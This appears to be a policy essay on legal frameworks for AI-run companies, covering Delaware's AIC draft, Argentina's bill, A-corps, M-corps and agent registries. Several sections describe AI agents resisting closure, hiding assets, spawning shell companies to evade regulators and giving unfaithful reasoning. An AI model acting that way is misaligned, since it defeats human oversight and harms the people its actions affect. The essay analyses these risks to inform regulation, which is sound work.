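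Critics have focused on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia, who sees "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm such companies might cause. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone.

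Both sides are partly right. The draft requires more of an AIC's owner than Delaware requires of most limited liability companies' owners, particularly in capital and records. But it also prevents victims from arguing that the company was only the owner's tool, which they might otherwise do to hold the owner liable. Baker's objection is therefore strongest where the minimum capital is small compared with the harm the business could do, and the draft lets the Secretary of State set that minimum. Tying the minimum to the likely cost of a serious accident, and requiring insurance that covers presumed intent, would answer much of the objection.

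Some critics also object to who is behind the plan. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the programme set it out with the founder of the firm building it. That firm, Norm Ai, leads a partnership with the state to develop the framework for participating companies. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what agreements the two had. Such a partnership can bring in expertise the state lacks, but a regulator should be able to disclose its terms. The state also has a financial interest, because taxes and fees from companies registered there supply about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would bring in more. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so the test itself would raise little, but a permanent law that attracted many companies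 could raise more.

Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore" AI-run companies, since so many businesses form there. That is a reason to study them, and a supervised test is a reasonable way to do so, but it does not show that the test needs a liability shield or secret records. Delaware's choices matter elsewhere because other states have often copied its company forms, as the newsletter The Innovation Attorney points out.

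### The congressional inquiry and the bill's prospects

On 26 October 2026, Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. Comer asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that owners and investors might escape liability for harm. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. TechSpot reports that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. In April, when the investor Mark Cuban wrote that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, Meyer had replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's programme.

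Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the bill, and the draft names no sponsor. Lawmakers could take it up after they return in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, Delaware's constitution requires three-fifths of the elected members of each chamber to approve it, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

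## Argentina's plan for companies without humans, and the dispute over it

Delaware's AIC would have no human manager, but it would have an owner represented by a named person. Some legal scholars have argued since 2014 that a founder can set up a company with no people at all, using the types of company that American law already offers.

### The memberless company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how to create a company that is run by software and has no owner. A founder forms a limited liability company and becomes its only member. She gives it an operating agreement, the private contract that governs such a company, which requires it to follow the decisions of a particular piece of software. She transfers the software, some money and any equipment to the company, then withdraws. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and its agreement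 still binds it to follow the software.

The last step is the doubtful one because, under the uniform act on which many states base their law, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the founder could override this rule in the operating agreement, because the act does not list it among the rules that an agreement cannot change. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed that reading. Bayern also proposed a second method, in which the founder sets up two companies and makes each the sole member of the other. Each company then has a member, but no human owns either. Courts do not seem to have ruled on either method.

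Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, took Bayern's argument as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he predicted that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where a controller that cannot go to prison has the greatest advantage. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they charter, so they could not tell which ones software controls. A company could also leave any state that tried to regulate it, and states that compete for company fees would have little reason to try. *How to Count AIs* describes LoPucki as favouring a ban, but his account of competition between states suggests that a ban by one government would achieve little.

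LoPucki thought a company would mainly disguise software, but Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai now works with Delaware, were more hopeful in a 2023 article in *Science*. They argued that the legal system may be readier for AI agents than many people think, and that putting an agent inside a company would mainly give injured people someone to sue. They also wanted developers to train agents to follow the law.

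### Milei's non-human corporation

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in the *Financial Times* to create "the non-human corporation", a company run by AI agents or robots. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* quotes him on its ownership: "Human shareholders may participate, but are not required." Milei argued that such companies require limited liability because software that uses its own judgment in unpredictable surroundings will sometimes cause harm. He compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credited with starting an era of rapid growth.

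Limited liability is a better argument for letting people invest in AI-run companies than for letting those companies operate without investors, because a company with no shareholders has no owners to protect from its debts. Limited liability might still protect a developer or founder who stayed involved.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper a few days later. A non-human corporation would presumably have the same rights as any other, so it could own assets, trade abroad, sue people and donate to political campaigns. Harari wrote of an AI chief executive that "it is unclear what kind of sanctions could keep it in check". He thought it might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, since that would amount to its death. He warned that a country granting AIs legal personhood could become an "AI state", where non-human corporations in effect rule the people.

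Milei answered by quoting Harari's book, according to *A Company That Was Nobody*, a blog post in favour of AI-run companies. Harari had written that people have always used fictions, such as companies, to organise collective work. This shows that a legislature can create a non-human corporation, which Harari had not denied. It doesn't answer his question about sanctions, because until now every company has included people the law could threaten.

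The Irish Times' columnist objects to Harari, arguing that ordinary corporations already pursue profit whatever harm they do to people. This is partly true. The Dutch East India Company, for example, massacred the people of the Banda Islands. But its crimes are a better reason to add human checks to companies than to remove existing ones.

### What the draft law says

Milei's government had already sent Congress a new companies law on 29 May, as Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* reports. The draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more modest than the president's article. Article 14 applies to a company of any type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. Such a company must declare this in its charter and include the word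 "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause.

The definition depends on a company's staff, not on who owns or manages it. Larkmoor would fall outside it because 12 people work there. A firm might avoid the label by hiring one person it needed for a routine task.

The draft also does not abolish owners. Article 1 requires one or more "persons" to contribute to a company, so Bayern's first method would not work, at least at the start. But a person can be another company, and Article 24 lets one single-member company own another, so a founder could put several companies between herself and the business. If no other rule prohibited it, she could also have the companies own each other in a loop, as in Bayern's second method.

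Other articles would make an automated company hard to locate physically. It could give an electronic address as its only address, and legal notices sent there would count as delivered. Delaware's draft, by contrast, requires someone to be in an office during business hours. Argentina's public registries could not add their own conditions, so a registrar could not insist on speaking to a human.

The draft treats victims better than Delaware law does in one respect. Under Article 3, a court can set aside the company's separate legal personality if someone uses it to break the law or defeat other people's rights, and can make its owners or controllers pay. The victim does not have to prove that anyone intended fraud, which matters when software made the decision, because there may have been no intent. But courts must apply the rule sparingly, and an owner could argue that a software agent's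 accident is different from using a company to break the law.

### The government's retreat

The minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the plan before the Senate on 24 June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as seeing no reason to think that companies without humans would be less safe. The bill then stalled until August, when the government's senators revived the committee debate (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

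On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, said the government now wanted "physical" people to be responsible for automated companies. The change followed criticism from invited experts. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called it a radical reversal and reported that such companies would now need a responsible human.

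Bullrich's suggested wording does not go that far. It would have the management body include at least one legal entity with enough expertise to control automated systems. A legal entity is a company or similar body, so a consulting firm could fill the position, and perhaps another automated company could too. The final text may close this gap, but if it doesn't, the responsible party that the law requires will not have to be human.

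The bill was still in the Senate's general legislation committee the next day, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), and in December Markovic still described Milei's category as a proposal. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies. Its title includes "human responsibility" and it would identify companies' real owners, but it would also let founders register a company within 24 hours.

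### A-corps

Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two law professors and a philosopher, think Milei is partly right. In *How to Count AIs*, they propose the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AIs run. Its main purpose is to settle which AI did what.

They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents, which use an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. The records show that an agent with an unfamiliar build number approved the connection, and nobody admits to sending it.

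To deal with this, the law first needs what Arbel, Salib and Goldstein call thin identity, a link between each act of an AI and a human who may be held responsible for it. They compare this to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Without such a link, a court cannot begin to assess whether anyone was careless.

But the responsible human may have been careful and still been unable to predict what the agent would do. They give the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They say it would be absurd if the law could punish only Walmart, when the employee knew his plans and could have chosen not to act on them. They want the law to give AI agents a similar reason to behave. This requires "thick identity", which means dividing the mass of copies and helpers into separate, lasting agents with stable goals. Otherwise a court might penalise one agent for what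 another had done, and the offender would have no reason to change.

An A-corp would provide thin identity through its registered human owners and a secure digital key. The owners would give the key to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. A contract or payment would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate.

In their view, thick identity would develop by itself. Agents need resources for almost any goal, above all the computing power they run on, and they would hold these resources through A-corps. A manager that shared its key with an unreliable agent could lose everything, so managers would grant permissions carefully and check how others used them. Companies whose managers failed to do this would run out of money, leaving those whose agents worked towards the same goals. A fine would then affect the agents that had caused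 the harm by taking away resources they needed.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls Argentina's Article 14 "a label, not a leash". It argues that making a company pay for harm its agents cause is useless if the victim cannot tell whose agents they were. The post proposes adding a digital registry, keys, disclosure of the human owners, and compulsory registration in fields such as finance and health care. In its view, this would also answer Harari, because the law would let authorities see an AI's assets and take them away.

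This is slightly unfair to the draft, which provides for a free public register and for publishing each company's owners and managers. But an owner on that register may be another company, and the register does not link any agent to the company it works for.

The key would help more with contracts than with accidents. A wholesaler can refuse to deal with an agent that shows no certificate, but the defence contractor in the story never had the chance to ask for one. An AI manager could try to avoid blame by signing its purchases but not its riskier acts. Investigators would then have to find out who had paid for the computing power.

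### Agents that don't guard their money

The A-corp argument depends on agents caring about losing assets, which current agents do unreliably. In Anthropic's vending-machine trials, the agents had a business to protect but protected it badly.

Other agents may have no reason to protect their resources. An agent that exists for ten minutes to complete one delivery needs resources only for those ten minutes, so a fine next year will not affect it. An agent with the narrow goal of keeping patients supplied might spend every dollar the company had on that goal. Because such an agent values money only as something to use up, the threat of losing what is left is a weak deterrent.

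An experiment by Emergence AI, a New York company, suggests that agents from different developers may also behave differently. The company simulated several societies of ten agents each for 15 days. According to The Irish Times, the society that Claude ran was fairly stable, while Grok's ended in a crime wave and collapse. ChatGPT's had no crime, but all its agents died within ten days. Those agents may have been incompetent or indifferent to their survival. Either way, they resemble neither Harari's chief executive that will do anything to avoid bankruptcy nor the careful managers on which the A-corp depends.

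Arbel, Salib and Goldstein can argue that selection will remove wasteful companies, which go broke whether or not their managers care. But this takes time. If careless companies have a 30% chance of failing each year, about 168 of 1,000 will still be trading after five years, and people will have dealt with all of them in the meantime. If the owners replace each failed company with another running on the same model, there will still be 1,000. Selection also favours companies that keep their money, whether or not they obey the law, so undetected fraud helps a company survive.

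If agents did guard their assets fiercely, Harari's worry would return. An agent that obeys the law to avoid fines also has a reason to hide its assets, fight every claim and resist closure. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges that researchers usually treat AIs' tendency to acquire resources as a danger, and proposes using it as leverage. That would work only if agents lose less by obeying the law than by evading it.

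### M-corps

Markovic reports that Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute think evasion would be easy for machine corporations, or "M-corps", which they call "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". An M-corp has nobody to imprison, and it can also multiply.

In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises decentralised autonomous organisations (groups that run largely through software), and do business in America and Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files several court challenges at once, moves any assets the regulator might reach into sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a computer attack in which one person operates many false identities, except that each identity is a real company that can sue.

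People already do this with shell companies, and courts can often order the return of assets that a debtor moved to avoid paying. But the group could do it faster. If a regulator took 90 days to freeze one company's accounts and a registry approved each application within a day, the group could form 90 new companies, one a day, by the time the freeze took effect. It could also file thousands of applications at once.

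Copying also weakens the A-corp argument. An agent may guard a company's assets if that company is all it has. But suppose copies with the same goals run 200 companies with $5 million each. Taking everything from one company removes only 0.5% of the resources behind those goals, so the agents could treat the loss as an ordinary business cost. The thick identity that matters would then belong to the group, but the law would treat the group as 200 separate companies. Disclosing the human owners would reveal some of these groups, though not those whose agents cooperate across companies with different owners. Legislators could make companies that share an owner and a set of coordinating agents pay each other's damages, but honest businesses with several subsidiaries would object.

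Hoel and Aguirre want each government to require every company that it charters or that does business on its territory to have an accountable, identifiable human who really controls it. A national registry would give each agent an identifier, like a car's number plate, linked to a human supervisor. They would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. Banks could refuse M-corps as customers under revised international standards against money laundering.

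The ban on unreadable reasoning addresses a real difficulty in proving what an M-corp intended. Prosecutors would look for evidence of intent in its agents' logs, which might contain billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read. However, readable reasoning is not always accurate. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that reasoning models often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. The ban would preserve useful evidence, but investigators would still need to test it by rerunning the agent's decision.

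At least four American states have laws against AI personhood. These laws would not stop M-corps, because an M-corp would be an ordinary company that uses software to make its decisions.

### Paying someone to be responsible

Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The problem dates back to at least 1999, when an English court disqualified a resident of the island of Sark who was nominally a director of more than 1,300 companies. A director working 2,000 hours a year could have given each company about an hour and a half each year.

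The threat of imprisoning a figurehead does little to deter a company. In the earlier example, the company gained $4 million on average from an illegal practice when nobody risked prison, but lost money when it had to pay a manager $5 million to take that risk. A company that needs only a person's name can hire whoever will lend it for the least money. If that person asks for $50,000, the company still gains $3.95 million on average.

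Argentina's draft prohibits partners from lending their names or hiding behind others, and makes those who do either liable without limit for debts the company cannot pay. The rule seems to concern owners, so it might not cover a paid manager, and unlimited liability would do little to deter someone with no money.

The proposals differ in whether they require a human at all:

| Proposal | Who must stand behind the software | Could that be a company? |
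|---|---|---|
| Argentina's draft of May 2026 | At least one owner | Yes |
| Bullrich's change of August 2026 | A person or legal entity in the management | Yes |
| Delaware's AIC | One owner, with a human representative if it is an entity | Yes |
| A-corp | Disclosed human owners | Not as the final owner |
| Hoel and Aguirre's rule | A human with real control | No |

*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes another rule, under which an entity would be dormant if its chain of owners and controllers ended in no human or accountable fiduciary, whether the links were shell companies or machines. The rule would apply to Bayern's two companies that own each other, but not to an entity whose chain ended with the man on Sark, because he is human.

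To exclude figureheads, the law would have to test what the accountable person can do. During an unannounced visit, a regulator could ask her to stop the agents, explain the company's main risks and find a particular transaction in the logs. The law could also limit how many companies one person may represent. A well-prepared figurehead would pass some of these tests, but he would have to learn a good deal about the business and would charge more for the role.

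Even a sincere person may lack control in practice. Larkmoor's chief executive can switch off 3,000 agents but cannot follow what they do. If the law required him to understand every decision, no mostly AI-operated firm could comply. A more realistic rule would require him to have the power to stop the agents, a tested system that alerts him, and enough time to respond. He would be liable for failing to maintain these. That standard is close to the negligence standard that one judge thought underlay the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

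### Registering agents and their authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* offers the most detailed plan for a registry. In November 2026 Natasha Blycha and six colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register AI systems as legal objects, much as states register ships, and attach each to at least one identified legal person. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly gave it authority.

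Under AULA, each agent would carry a legal document, written partly in code, that software would check when the agent acts. Larkmoor might authorise a purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000 on orders from licensed wholesalers. If a wholesaler lost its licence in the morning, the check could block an order to it that afternoon. Revoking the agent's registered authority would work as a "legal kill switch", because other companies' systems would stop accepting its orders.

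This goes further than a number plate, which helps to trace an agent only after it has acted. But it works much better for some rules than others. Software can easily check an amount against a limit of $10,000, but deciding whether an order is reasonable takes judgment, and the checking software might make the same mistakes as the agent. The legal person behind an agent could also be a company with little money, so AULA would still need a rule about accountable humans.

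All these registries would have to handle short-lived agents. If each of Larkmoor's 3,000 agents started ten helpers a day, the company would register 2.7 million helpers in a 90-day quarter. Registering the company and its long-running agents would be more practical, with each helper carrying the identifier of the agent that started it.

A criminal could leave his agents unregistered. Blycha and her colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the framework are one of AULA's limits, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents to their systems. If banks, large retailers and computing providers did so, an unregistered agent would find it hard to do much legitimate business, but it could still send fraudulent emails to people who had never heard of the registry.

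### Dissolving a company, and companies from elsewhere

Some scholars think the problem of control has a simpler solution. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes humans, who have rights that a state did not create, from companies, which exist only because a state chartered them. It argues that AI-run companies already have an off-switch, because a state can dissolve a company it has chartered.

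A dissolved company cannot carry on ordinary business, and a liquidator sells its assets to pay its debts. But dissolving the company does not stop its software, which may keep running on computers that somebody else owns. States also cannot usually dissolve companies at will. Argentina's draft would dissolve a company with a lawful purpose only if crime were its main and continuing business. The draft would not require a conviction, and any money left after paying creditors would go to public education. Six weeks of poisonous labels would not make crime Larkmoor's main business, so this rule would not dissolve it. The draft could let a court suspend a company's agents after a single serious incident, which would be a more useful way to stop them.

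A state also cannot dissolve a company that another country chartered. American courts generally apply the law of the place of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, including who may manage it. If Larkmoor moved its purchasing business into a Marshall Islands company without human directors, Delaware's rule that directors must be natural persons would not apply to that company. European countries have even less freedom to refuse one another's companies. In 1999 the EU's highest court held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company merely because its Danish owners had formed it in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. If one EU country allowed companies without humans, the others might have to admit them too, at least until the EU agreed on a common rule.

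LoPucki's prediction of a race between jurisdictions is plausible, because a small country can earn fees from companies that cause harm elsewhere. But the places where the customers live have some power. *How to Count AIs* suggests attaching requirements to things a company cannot easily do without, such as access to American markets and computing power. An online pharmacy needs a licence wherever its patients live, so a state could require any pharmacy that ships there to name a human who can stop the shipments, no matter where the company was formed. This would work less well for a company that trades digital currency and runs a downloadable model on its own computers, because it may need neither a licence nor a bank.

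Governments would also have to know who owns the foreign companies seeking to do business in their countries. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their human owners, but kept the requirement for foreign companies that register to do business in the US, so a Marshall Islands company might have to name an owner when an identical Delaware company would not. Hoel and Aguirre have not settled how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies formed in another, but each government could begin with the companies it charters.
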